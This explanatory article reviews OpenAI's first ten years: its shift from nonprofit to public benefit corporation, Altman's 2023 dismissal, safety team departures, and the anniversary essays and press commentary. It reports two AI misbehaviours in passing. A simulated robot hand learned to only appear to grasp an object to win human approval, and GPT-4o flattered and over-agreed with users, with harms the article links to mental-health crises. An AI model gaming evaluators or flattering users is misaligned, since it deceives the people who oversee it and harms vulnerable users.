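# OpenAI's tenth anniversary: how the company and the press judged its first decade

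## From nonprofit laboratory to public benefit corporation, 2015 to 2025

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco, best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. It began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. By its tenth anniversary, on 11 December 2025, it had become a for-profit company worth about $500 billion, and the original nonprofit held roughly a quarter of the shares. OpenAI's leaders and a small number of news outlets marked the date with posts, articles and columns. They mostly took the intervening history for granted, and few of them examined its most disputed episodes at any length: the board's dismissal of the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, and the departures of safety researchers in 2024.

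### The founding promise and the Charter

In its first announcement, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a nonprofit that would advance "digital intelligence" to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, were its co-chairs. Ilya Sutskever, a machine-learning researcher from Google, directed the research, and Greg Brockman, formerly of the payments company Stripe, was chief technology officer. Seven more engineers and scientists completed the founding team. The founders argued that a laboratory with no shareholders could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest. They said they would encourage researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world.

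The founders wrote little about safety. They warned that human-level AI could do damage on a scale hard to imagine "if built or used incorrectly", but they announced no programme of safety research and no rule for deciding when a system was too dangerous to release. They wrote that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", but the sentence on OpenAI's own site now ends "as possible". Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) reproduced the original wording on the day, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) also quoted it.

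The donors, among them Musk, Altman, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, the investor Peter Thiel and Amazon Web Services, had "committed $1 billion", but far less arrived. OpenAI (2024) put the total at under $45 million from Musk and over $90 million from everyone else. Cloud-computing credits and discounts from Amazon, Microsoft and Google added at least another $100 million. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk wanted a bigger number to avoid "sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending", according to an email reproduced by Fortune (2024). He offered to cover whatever the others did not. Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, still wrote of a $1 billion endowment.

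By early 2017 the founders had concluded that their goal would take billions of dollars a year, mostly for computing power, and that donations could not supply that much. According to the account OpenAI published in response to a lawsuit by Musk, he and the other founders agreed later that year to create a for-profit entity, but then disagreed over who would run it. Musk wanted majority ownership, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive. The others refused, and Musk left in February 2018.

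OpenAI published its Charter, a statement of principles, later that year. The Charter states the mission in the form OpenAI still uses, to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is economic, based on whether a system can do the work of paid workers and not on whether it thinks or understands as people do.

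OpenAI also made an unusual promise in the Charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it, because a race in the final stage might leave no time for precautions. This would typically apply if the rival had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements and named no outside judge, so the promise depended on its own leaders deciding that a rival was both ahead and trustworthy. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI left the promise out of the new principles it issued in April 2026. The founders' commitment to openness had also weakened by the time of the Charter, in which OpenAI said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce what it published.

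### The capped-profit company

In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which could raise money by selling stakes to investors and could also grant stakes to employees. It called this a "capped-profit" company. Each investor negotiated a cap on returns with OpenAI in advance, and any return above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. For the first investors, the cap was 100 times the amount invested. If a $10 million investment produced $1.5 billion, the investor would receive $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive the other $500 million.

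The cap of a hundredfold return was too high to limit what investors could earn from a moderately successful company. OpenAI reasoned that AGI would be worth many times more than the caps, so most of the value would not go to investors. Ben Recht, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley whom Kahn interviewed, called the whole enterprise a "weird Silicon Valley vanity project".

The nonprofit's board, which had no duty to maximize profit, kept control and could, on paper, overrule the investors. Investors and employees signed papers, headed by a large purple box, accepting that the company's duty to the Charter came before their returns, even if they lost some or all of their stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

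Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. OpenAI wanted the money for computing power (OpenAI, 2019), and Microsoft became its exclusive cloud provider, so part of the investment was likely to return to Microsoft as payment for cloud services. Brockman said the obvious way to pay for the research was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus". OpenAI would instead license some of its pre-AGI technology, with Microsoft as preferred partner. He told Kahn that Microsoft's stake was "significant but not majority". OpenAI did not disclose the cap on Microsoft's returns.

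OpenAI dropped its plan to avoid products after about a year. OpenAI (2024) later explained that by 2020 it had to show investors that its technology could earn revenue before AGI, so it built its first commercial product. ChatGPT followed in 2022 and had more than 300 million weekly users by the end of 2024.

### The 2023 board crisis

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, using the strongest power that the 2019 structure gave it. The remaining directors were Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo of the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University. In a statement that OpenAI (2023) released, the board said it dismissed Altman because he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered its ability to do its job. The board gave no examples. It also removed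 Brockman as chairman, and Fortune (2023) reported that he resigned from the company hours later.

Altman returned within five days. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees had signed a letter threatening to leave, and Microsoft had offered to hire them along with Altman and Brockman. One speaker quoted in ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) called Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella's contacts with OpenAI "instrumental" both in the reinstatement and in the choice of a new board. The old directors had the legal right to remove a chief executive, but they could not make the staff stay, and OpenAI ran on Microsoft's computers. Toner and McCauley left the board as part of the settlement.

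Witnesses in Musk's lawsuit gave a fuller explanation of Altman's removal in 2026. Musk lost the case, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Toner told the court that there had been no single cause. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) quotes her describing a "pattern of behavior" concerning "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". Sutskever, who had started the effort to remove Altman, confirmed that he had written a memo for the board attributing to Altman a "consistent pattern of lying" and a habit of setting executives against one another. He had been considering the removal for at least a year, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He added in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* that D'Angelo, or perhaps all three independent directors, had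 asked him to collect the supporting screenshots.

Mira Murati, the technology chief whom the board made interim chief executive, had similar complaints. She testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). McCauley's testimony bore most directly on the nonprofit's purpose. The structure could resist investors only if the chief executive kept the board informed, but she testified that "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", Piedmont Exedra reported.

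All this came out in a case against Altman, and several of the witnesses had lost a dispute with him, but they were under oath and their accounts agree. Altman denied the charge and told the jury that he was honest and trustworthy. Sutskever said he had signed the letter asking for Altman's return because he feared that the company would otherwise be destroyed, which does not mean he had changed his mind about the memo. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI's new board concluded in March 2024 that trust had broken down, that concerns about product safety had not caused the decision, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Neither account supports the common belief that the directors fired Altman over a dangerous discovery. Their complaint was about oversight, which bore on safety indirectly because a board needs reliable information to judge whether a release is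 safe.

### The safety departures of 2024

In July 2023, four months before the crisis, OpenAI had set up a Superalignment team under Sutskever and Jan Leike to find ways of keeping superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability across intellectual tasks, under human control. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after creating it.

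Leike gave his reasons on X, writing that he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's priorities for some time, that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power for its research, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. The company said it was spreading the team's work across its other research groups.

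Miles Brundage, who led the advisory team on AGI Readiness, left more amicably that October. He wanted to research and publish with more independence than a company could offer, and OpenAI said it supported his decision. But he also wrote that no leading laboratory, including OpenAI, was ready for AGI, and neither was the rest of the world. OpenAI disbanded his team too.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on it, testified in 2026 that during her years at the company it had become less focused on research and more on commercial products, and that the directors who arrived after the crisis lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. OpenAI gave the team's members the chance to find other jobs in the company, but Campbell saw none that would let her continue the work, so she left. (Piedmont Exedra's report of her testimony dates the end of both teams to late 2024, but Superalignment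 ended several months earlier.) Musk's lawyers had called her as a witness, and people who resign are not a representative sample of a workforce. Leike's complaint about computing power is harder to dismiss, because OpenAI had promised a specific amount and Altman's reply did not dispute the complaint.

### The recapitalization

By then OpenAI was preparing to change its legal form again. Under the plan of December 2024, the subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would take shares and pursue charity in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI again argued that it needed capital, and that investors who could provide enough of it wanted conventional shares. The Decoder's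 *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024) reported that Brundage saw "red flags" in the plan and worried that a well-funded charity on the side would leave the PBC free to turn into a normal company.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, could block the restructuring. They supervised OpenAI's nonprofit because it was incorporated in Delaware and held charitable assets in California. Delaware's attorney general also represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case were formally all of humanity. Jennings had opened a review in October 2024. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect the charity's assets.

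On 5 May 2025 OpenAI (2025) conceded the central point and said it would keep the nonprofit in control, after talks with civic leaders and the offices of the California and Delaware attorneys general. It still planned to remove the profit caps. Altman wrote that they had made sense when one AGI effort might dominate, but made less sense "in a world of many great AGI companies". Ten days later, in OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), the company's lawyers told Rob Bonta, the California attorney general, that the petition rested on "serious misconceptions".

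OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation holds about 26% of the shares, worth some $130 billion, Microsoft holds roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors hold 47%. No shareholder's profit is capped. The Foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

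The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI Group, so if the Group paid out $1 billion to its shareholders, the Foundation would receive about $260 million. The Foundation also controls the Group's board through a special class of stock, which lets it alone appoint directors regardless of the size of its stake. Microsoft owns slightly more of the company but does not appoint any directors.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) identifies a limit on the Foundation's control in the Group's certificate of incorporation. Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation objects, a removal would need the support of holders of about nine-tenths of the other shares, and could not pass without Microsoft.

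Not For Private Gain, a campaign whose statement a former OpenAI employee and several legal advocates signed, compared the result with what came before. Its comparison, in short form:

| | Capped-profit company, 2019–2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Terms of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Full, at management level | None beyond a minority shareholder's | Appoints directors; approves safety and security decisions |
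| Mission ahead of profit | Always | No | On safety and security only |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | Reportedly about 2%, plus all profit above the caps | Reportedly 9–19% | 26%, plus the warrant |

The nonprofit went from owning little and controlling everything to owning a great deal and controlling less.

The attorneys general attached conditions to their consent. California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) overlap heavily. The main terms are these:

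- The Foundation's board alone appoints the Group's directors and can remove them. The Group needs its written approval to change the mission or sell the company.
- The Group has the same mission as the Foundation and must publish the Charter as the principles for carrying it out.
- On safety and security, the Group's directors may consider only the mission, and must disregard shareholders' financial interests.
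- The Safety and Security Committee stays with the Foundation. It can halt the release of a model even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may observe the Group's board but not sit on it. Within a year at least one more Foundation director must leave the Group's board.
- Independent directors form a majority of the Group's board.
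- The Group gives the Foundation access to its research, models and staff.
- The Group reports publicly each year on its progress toward the mission. Its senior staff meet California's officials quarterly, and the Foundation gives California 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control or mission.

Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, argued that the public had gained. In *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), he pointed out that the nonprofit now had major resources before AGI arrived, and announced an initial $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and to technical protection against AI's risks. He called the result "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry". Jennings stressed that safety came first. Even Not For Private Gain called the outcome a "substantial improvement" on the first plan, chiefly because the committee can stop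 a release and only the mission counts in safety decisions.

Its members also thought the public had lost a good deal. Under the old structure the nonprofit would have governed AGI itself, and Microsoft's licence excluded AGI, so OpenAI could have chosen not to commercialize it at all, an option it no longer has. The mission no longer outranks profit in matters such as lobbying. The Foundation has a reason to favour speed because it holds a warrant that pays out only if the shares rise tenfold. The full scope of the safety committee's powers appears to be set out in a September 2024 document that OpenAI has not published.

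The two sides cannot settle their argument over price with published figures. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* cites the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who argued that fair value would have left the nonprofit with more than half the company, because it was selling its claim on the trillions that AGI might bring. Ordinary shares are worth more than that claim if OpenAI becomes only a very large business, but may be worth far less if it succeeds as its founders hoped. Comparing the two would require the investors' caps and the terms of the warrant, neither of which OpenAI has fully disclosed.

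The deepest objection is that the directors would largely be supervising themselves, since every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the Group's board. "There's a bazillion conflicts of interest here," Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told CalMatters (*OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, 2025). OpenAI argued that shared directors avoid "fragmented governance", and California required them to take annual training on their separate duties, which the Group's own compliance chief would help provide. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, thought the agreement envisioned a "pretty active role" for the safety committee, but that the committee's worth would depend on who sat on it and how active they were. The conditions gave OpenAI until 28 October 2026 to move a second director off the Group's board.

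## What OpenAI's leaders wrote on the anniversary

Two of OpenAI's senior executives published essays on 11 December 2025. Sam Altman, a co-founder, told the company's story in fewer than a thousand words in *Ten years*. Fidji Simo, who ran the product business and had joined four months earlier, described the culture she had found in *Joining OpenAI at 10*. Both presented OpenAI's commercial growth as progress towards its mission.

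### From "15 nerds" to ChatGPT

Altman begins with "15 nerds sitting around trying to figure out how to make progress", who look "unreasonably optimistic" to him in the old photographs. They had strong convictions but struggled to decide what to work on. He skips most of the early projects and highlights three results from 2017.

One came from Dota 2, a video game played between two teams of five. OpenAI built a bot for the simpler one-against-one version and trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. The bot learned by playing against copies of itself, without imitating human games, and in August 2017 it beat the professional player Danil Ishutin on stage. Other players soon beat it with odd tactics that had probably never come up in its training.

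OpenAI's researchers found the "sentiment neuron" in a language model they had trained only to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. The activity of this one unit tracked whether a review was favourable, although the researchers had not given the model labels for this. Altman writes that the model "undeniably" learned semantics and not just syntax. His claim is fair for one aspect of meaning, sentiment. The result also suggested that a model could learn a good deal about the world by predicting text, an idea that became the basis of the GPT series.

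Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, worked on goals that are hard to score, such as a graceful backflip. They showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated figure and asked which came closer to the goal. A second model learned to predict the answers, and the researchers used those predictions as the reward for training the figure. The backflip took about 900 comparisons.

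Altman calls this "a rudimentary path to aligning an AI with human values". "Rudimentary" is accurate, because the method teaches a system to do what people approve of when they see it, which can differ from what they want. In one of the experiments, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

In hindsight, Altman chose well. ChatGPT combined the last two ideas, as its model was trained to predict text and then adjusted to people's preferences. Large-scale reinforcement learning returned in the "reasoning" models that OpenAI released from 2024. He concludes from 2017 that each result needed "massive computational power". That need also led the founders to quarrel that year over who would run a for-profit company, but Altman mentions only "how to get money for bigger computers".

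He covers the next five years in half a sentence: "We pressed on and made the technology better". In those years OpenAI developed GPT-2 and GPT-3 and created its capped-profit company. He then turns to ChatGPT and GPT-4, after which, he writes, AGI "was no longer a crazy thing to consider". He remembers the three years since as stressful, with hundreds of decisions every week.

### The argument over releasing early

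Altman spends the most space defending the decision to adopt iterative deployment, the policy of releasing successive systems early so that the developer and society can learn from their use. He calls it "one of our best decisions ever" and says it was controversial at the time but has become the industry standard.

OpenAI had explained its reasoning more fully that March, in a statement that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. The company once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump. On that view, today's systems matter mainly as practice, and developers should treat them with more caution than their apparent abilities warrant. OpenAI now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, so it believes the best way to make the next one safe is to observe how people use and misuse the current one.

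This argument is strong as long as each system resembles the one before it closely enough for the lessons to carry over, and the mistakes are small enough to recover from. Bad legal advice from a chatbot is a recoverable mistake, but helping someone make a pathogen may not be, so the developer would want to find that problem before release.

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, in February 2019. It held back the full model for fear of misuse and released larger and larger versions over nine months. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) called that fear "a misplaced worry" that nevertheless led the company to discover iterative deployment. Miles Brundage, who later led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, disputes this account. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, he argues that the gradual release of GPT-2 was itself iterative, and that many safety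 experts appreciated the caution given what people knew at the time.

They disagree about more than who had the idea first. In 2019 OpenAI released a weak version of GPT-2, looked for harm, and then released a stronger one, but it released ChatGPT to the whole public at once and corrected it afterwards. Both count as iterative deployment, so a company cannot use that principle alone to decide when to wait.

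Critics mainly object that an early release also starts a race. Google announced a rival chatbot, Bard, about ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared. Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, argued in a 2023 paper with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels that ChatGPT's release seemed to have pushed other companies into cutting corners, and praised Anthropic for holding back its own chatbot, Claude. One can reply that Google already had a comparable system, LaMDA, in its laboratory, so the race had begun before ChatGPT and the release at least let the public see it.

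The reply does not fully answer the objection, because the benefit Altman claims depends on the pace of releases. He wrote in April 2026 that society and technology evolve together and that this "requires time". If each release prompts competitors to hurry out the next, people have less time to adapt to any of them. As for the industry standard he cites, other companies may have copied OpenAI because early release works, or because they felt they could not wait once a competitor had released early.

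OpenAI has since conceded part of this. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, want shared rules so that cautious laboratories are not left behind. They wrote that pausing the training and testing of their most capable models that September had come "at a real competitive cost". Altman had also said in April, though not in the anniversary post, that iterative deployment is not OpenAI's only safety strategy and that the company may at times have to work with governments and rivals to solve serious problems before it goes further.

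### Downsides, mistakes and superintelligence

Altman also writes that the world has "done a good job so far" of limiting the harm that AI could do, but he does not say which harms he means or who dealt with them. The defence of iterative deployment depends on this claim, because the policy would look much worse if early releases had done serious harm that nobody contained. There was already evidence against the claim. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. The company denied responsibility. One lawsuit does not refute a judgment about the whole world, but readers cannot assess that judgment without some account of the harms.

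He is similarly brief about mistakes, saying that the team got many decisions right and that the wrong ones "are mostly my fault". This is gracious but commits him to very little, because he does not identify any of them. The directors who dismissed him in 2023 had complained specifically about his candour with them, and accepting blame in general does not address that complaint.

He is much bolder about the future, writing, "In ten more years, I believe we are almost certain to build superintelligence." He does not define superintelligence. "We" could mean humanity, but he has just been discussing OpenAI's research and product plans, and The Decoder took it to mean the company.

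Altman grew more confident after 2023. That year he, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* that it was "conceivable" that AI would exceed expert skill in most domains within ten years, and they called for strong public oversight of the most powerful systems. By June 2025 Altman was writing that "the takeoff has started", as quoted in TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course correct*. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations*, from the month before the anniversary, gave a more specific and more modest forecast. The company expected AI to make very small discoveries in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond.

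Altman supports his ten-year forecast mainly with past progress. He writes that OpenAI has an AI that does better than most of the smartest people at "our most difficult intellectual competitions", probably meaning the mathematics and programming contests at which its models excelled in 2025. Those contests have short, well-defined problems with checkable answers, so success in them is real but partial evidence about superintelligence. He expects the future to "feel weird" but daily life to change very little. He does not mention the risk of losing control of a superintelligent system, which was a reason OpenAI set up its Superalignment team two years earlier.

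### What Altman left out

Altman's post does not mention OpenAI's nonprofit, his dismissal, the departures of safety staff, Elon Musk, Microsoft or the recapitalization, which OpenAI had completed six weeks earlier. He describes the company's growth as "going from nothing to a massive company" but does not say what kind of company it became.

Some of these omissions are normal for an anniversary message, since people do not usually recount their firing in one. Altman also says he will skip the stories, adding "I hope someone will write a history of them someday". He names no colleagues or investors, so he did not leave out only Musk or Microsoft. Brockman later discussed the early years and the events of 2023 in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, from September 2026.

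Altman's omission of the nonprofit is harder to excuse, because his post ends with the mission and the nonprofit is supposed to hold the company to it. He also had a defence ready. A few weeks earlier, Musk had accused him on X of having "stolen a non-profit". Altman replied that he had taken "the thing you left for dead" and helped to make it what should be "the largest non-profit ever", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Musk, Altman Reignite Feud as OpenAI Reshapes Under New Foundation*. That claim about OpenAI's first decade is arguable, and more interesting than most of what he put in the post.

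### Simo on products and safety

Simo joined OpenAI from the grocery delivery company Instacart, which she had led since 2021, after a decade at Meta. OpenAI announced her appointment in May 2025, and she was CEO of Applications at the anniversary. Her title had changed to CEO of AGI deployment by the time she gave up full-time work in July 2026. She became a part-time adviser to recover from a chronic illness, according to eNCA's *OpenAI number two Simo steps down to focus on health* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI's CEO Of Applications Fidji Simo To Step Down Amid Health Struggles* (2026) reported that other executives would divide her duties.

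By her count, OpenAI had 800 million weekly users and a million business customers, although its founders had never planned to build a consumer or business product. Even so, she writes that products "are understood as steps along the journey to achieving AGI", and that staff often debate whether a successful product would distract from the mission. One of her examples is Sora, a video generator that researchers developed to help AI understand physics. Only later did the company see that it could become an app. She also says that OpenAI designs its products to help people reach their goals, not to maximize the time they spend using them.

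Almost any profitable product can serve AGI research by earning money for computers and showing how people use a model. That includes the personal shopping agent Simo mentions, so her account would be more convincing if she had named a promising product that OpenAI turned down. In 2019 Brockman worried that products would distract OpenAI from its research. Simo describes her job as creating "the best product company in the world" without damaging the research laboratory, so she evidently saw some danger too.

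She writes that safety has been part of OpenAI's "DNA" from the beginning, and Altman uses the same word. The founders said little about safety in their announcement, but the work on human preferences, which followed within two years, supports her claim that alignment was among OpenAI's earliest research. However, that work's three OpenAI authors, Christiano, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, had all left by the anniversary, Amodei and Brown to help found Anthropic.

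Her most distinctive claim is that "safety is everyone's job" at OpenAI now, and that every team feels responsible for its own technology. At other companies, she says, safety is the last check before a launch, often done by "a separate team acting as a gatekeeper". She may have had Meta, her former employer, in mind, since Fortune had reported the month before that she thought Meta's team had failed to anticipate risks. She also sees safety as a field for invention, citing OpenAI's "confessions" technique, which trains a model to report separately on where it broke its instructions.

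Shared responsibility has advantages. The engineers who build a feature often see first how it could go wrong, and they can fix problems more easily during design than in the week of a launch. A safety team that sees the product last can do little except delay it, which makes the team unpopular and its warnings easy to discount.

But without a gatekeeper, everyone involved in the decision may have an interest in launching. A team responsible for both the release date and the safety check has to resolve any conflict between them itself, under pressure and perhaps without leaving a record. If the release turns out badly, it may be hard to say who should have stopped it. Banks commonly use both arrangements. Lenders and traders answer for the risks they take, and a separate risk department checks them. Simo presents the two arrangements as alternatives and counts the absence of "tension between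 two sides" as a benefit, but an independent check is useful partly because of that tension.

A separate team is no guarantee either. Jan Leike said that Superalignment, which was a separate team, still struggled to get computing power. A gatekeeper needs authority as well as independence, and OpenAI had just agreed to keep one that formally has both, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. Simo does not mention the committee, although it could have stopped the launch of any new model her products relied on.

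## What the press wrote in December 2025

On the day Simo described OpenAI as still anchored to research and safety, the journalist Casey Newton wrote in his newsletter, Platformer, that it was turning into an ordinary business. His column, *OpenAI is a normal company now* (2025), makes the most detailed argument of the press pieces on the anniversary. Newton discloses at the top that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, a direct competitor. That is a reason to read him with some care, but most of his evidence concerns what OpenAI's executives said and did, which readers can judge for themselves.

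### The "normal company" argument

Newton starts with what used to make OpenAI odd. It was a start-up inside a nonprofit, its board had fired Altman as chief executive and quickly reinstated him, and its senior people kept leaving to found rival companies. It had also promised to stop work and help a competitor that came close to AGI. By the end of 2025, he writes, much of this had faded. The profit caps were gone, and Altman was secure in his job and hiring experienced managers, most recently Denise Dresser, the former head of Slack, to run sales. OpenAI still acknowledged the dangers of powerful AI, but Newton thought it now had mainly the usual worries of a consumer business, such as slowing growth and losing customers.

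His first evidence is the "code red" Altman had declared a little over a week earlier. Google's chatbot, Gemini, had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October, while use of ChatGPT had been flat since the summer. Altman told staff to concentrate on ChatGPT itself and to put off work on advertising, shopping agents and a daily news digest called Pulse. In October, when the alert was still "orange", Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had told employees that OpenAI aimed to raise daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

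This alone shows little, because a laboratory that wants to influence how the world uses AI needs users, and Altman's order delayed two of the most commercial projects on the list. Newton's better example is GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT for much of the year, where safety and growth conflicted. GPT-4o flattered people and agreed with them too readily, and Newton writes that it led to a sharp rise in mental health problems among users. OpenAI reduced the flattery, and people then used ChatGPT less. The company spent much of the following months looking for ways to regain their attention without bringing back the delusions.

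He calls such changes "science experiments on live human beings". On the anniversary, the estate of a woman killed by her son sued OpenAI. Before killing her and himself, the son had a series of delusional conversations with ChatGPT.

The GPT-4o episode arguably reflects well on OpenAI, which made its product less engaging once it saw the harm. Newton focuses more on what OpenAI did next, which was to treat the lost engagement as a problem to solve. He gives no figures for the rise in mental health problems or the fall in use, so it is hard to tell how much growth OpenAI gave up or how much safer the product became.

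In his column, Newton describes Sora, the video generator, very differently from Simo. She had presented it as research that later turned out to make a good app. Newton focuses on the app, an endless feed of generated video that OpenAI optimized in the same way as TikTok. Altman had acknowledged that it was partly a way to pay for the company's enormous costs, and another executive said that OpenAI had launched it with weaker copyright protections than rights holders expected because this made it more competitive. Both accounts can be true, since the research may well have come first, but that does not explain why OpenAI chose a feed.

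Simo also told reporters that day that ChatGPT would get an "adult mode" for erotica and sexual role-play in the first quarter of 2026. Newton doesn't object to adults using such a mode, but he worries that lonely people will come to depend on a chatbot they pay $20 or more a month for. By OpenAI's own estimates, millions of users already had an unhealthy relationship with ChatGPT.

Newton concedes a fair amount to the other side. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 that day and reported that the model matched or beat professionals in 70.9% of comparisons on GDPval, a test of office work from 44 occupations. The company also said the model responded better to users who mentioned suicide or self-harm and refused fewer reasonable requests. If so, OpenAI had made one product both safer and more appealing. It had also warned the day before that its next models would carry a high risk of helping people carry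 out cyberattacks. Newton still concludes that OpenAI is "more worried about user churn than it is most days about catastrophe".

Newton's claim is about OpenAI's attention, which outsiders can judge only from memos, launches and interviews. Managers at almost any company talk about sales every day, and a good safety team can still work well while they do. Numbers on safety staff, computing power or postponed releases would be a better test, but Newton has none. He may also idealize the past. He praises OpenAI's early years as "weirdly focused on preventing harm", but the founders' announcement contained almost nothing about how they would prevent it.

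Altman had already rejected the label in a letter of May 2025, writing that OpenAI "is not a normal company and never will be". Yet he wrote approvingly that it was moving to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock", in a passage that the forum thread *Can some business person give us a summary on PBCs* reproduces. Altman was announcing that the nonprofit would stay in control, so his claim was about who governs the company, while Newton's is about how it behaves. Newton's largest omission is that the Foundation still appointed every director and its safety committee could halt a release. But OpenAI would still behave as he describes if the Foundation never used those powers against the company's commercial interests, and six weeks after the recapitalization nobody could know whether it would use them.

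OpenAI's spending commitments, one of the oddities on Newton's list, were still far out of proportion to its revenue. Fortune (2025) put its infrastructure commitments at roughly $1.4 trillion, for computing equipment that would draw 30 gigawatts of power, and its revenue at about $13 billion a year. The company had therefore promised to spend about a hundred times its annual revenue, which normal companies do not do. The commitments also help explain the behaviour that Newton dislikes, because a company that owes so much cannot easily let its growth stall.

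### Collapse, sale or $200 billion a year

Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI turns 10 today. Where will it be in another decade?* (2025) also raised the concern that OpenAI might not grow fast enough. It put the question in its title to two critics and drew on a bank's research. Catherine Flick, an AI ethicist at the University of Staffordshire, predicted that within ten years either OpenAI would have "completely imploded", with its assets going to a private equity firm or something similar, or another company would have bought it.

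Flick thought OpenAI had begun with "a fairly legitimate scientific question" and a social conscience, in a complicated nonprofit form that was always going to cause trouble. Now, she said, it was a for-profit company that had "completely shared any responsibility for social benefit" and embraced "growth at all costs". ("Shared" is almost certainly a slip for "shed".)

Her remark about growth fits Newton's evidence, but "completely" goes too far. The Foundation had just promised $25 billion for medicine and protection against AI's risks. That may not be enough, and the money may not reach the right people, but neither would mean that OpenAI had given up all responsibility.

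The article reports no reasoning for her forecast. A sale would need the Foundation's written approval, and very few buyers could afford OpenAI unless its value fell a long way from $500 billion. A takeover would therefore probably follow a collapse or near-collapse, so the two outcomes she describes are less distinct than they sound.

Ross Sandler, an analyst at the bank Barclays, was far more optimistic. He judged OpenAI to be six to 12 months ahead of its competitors in most areas, although Google was catching up. Barclays estimated that revenue could rise from $13 billion in 2025 to $200 billion by 2030, about 44% of it from ChatGPT. Revenue would have to grow by more than 70% a year for five years to reach that level. Sandler noted that OpenAI needed to turn only a low single-digit percentage of its users into paying customers to meet its current targets, a much smaller share than Tinder,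 Spotify and Duolingo convert.

Sandler also argued that once people are used to a service, a latecomer finds it hard to win them over. But Gemini had added 200 million monthly users in three months, which suggests that habit was not stopping people from trying something else. The figure does not refute Sandler, because many of those users may have kept using ChatGPT as well.

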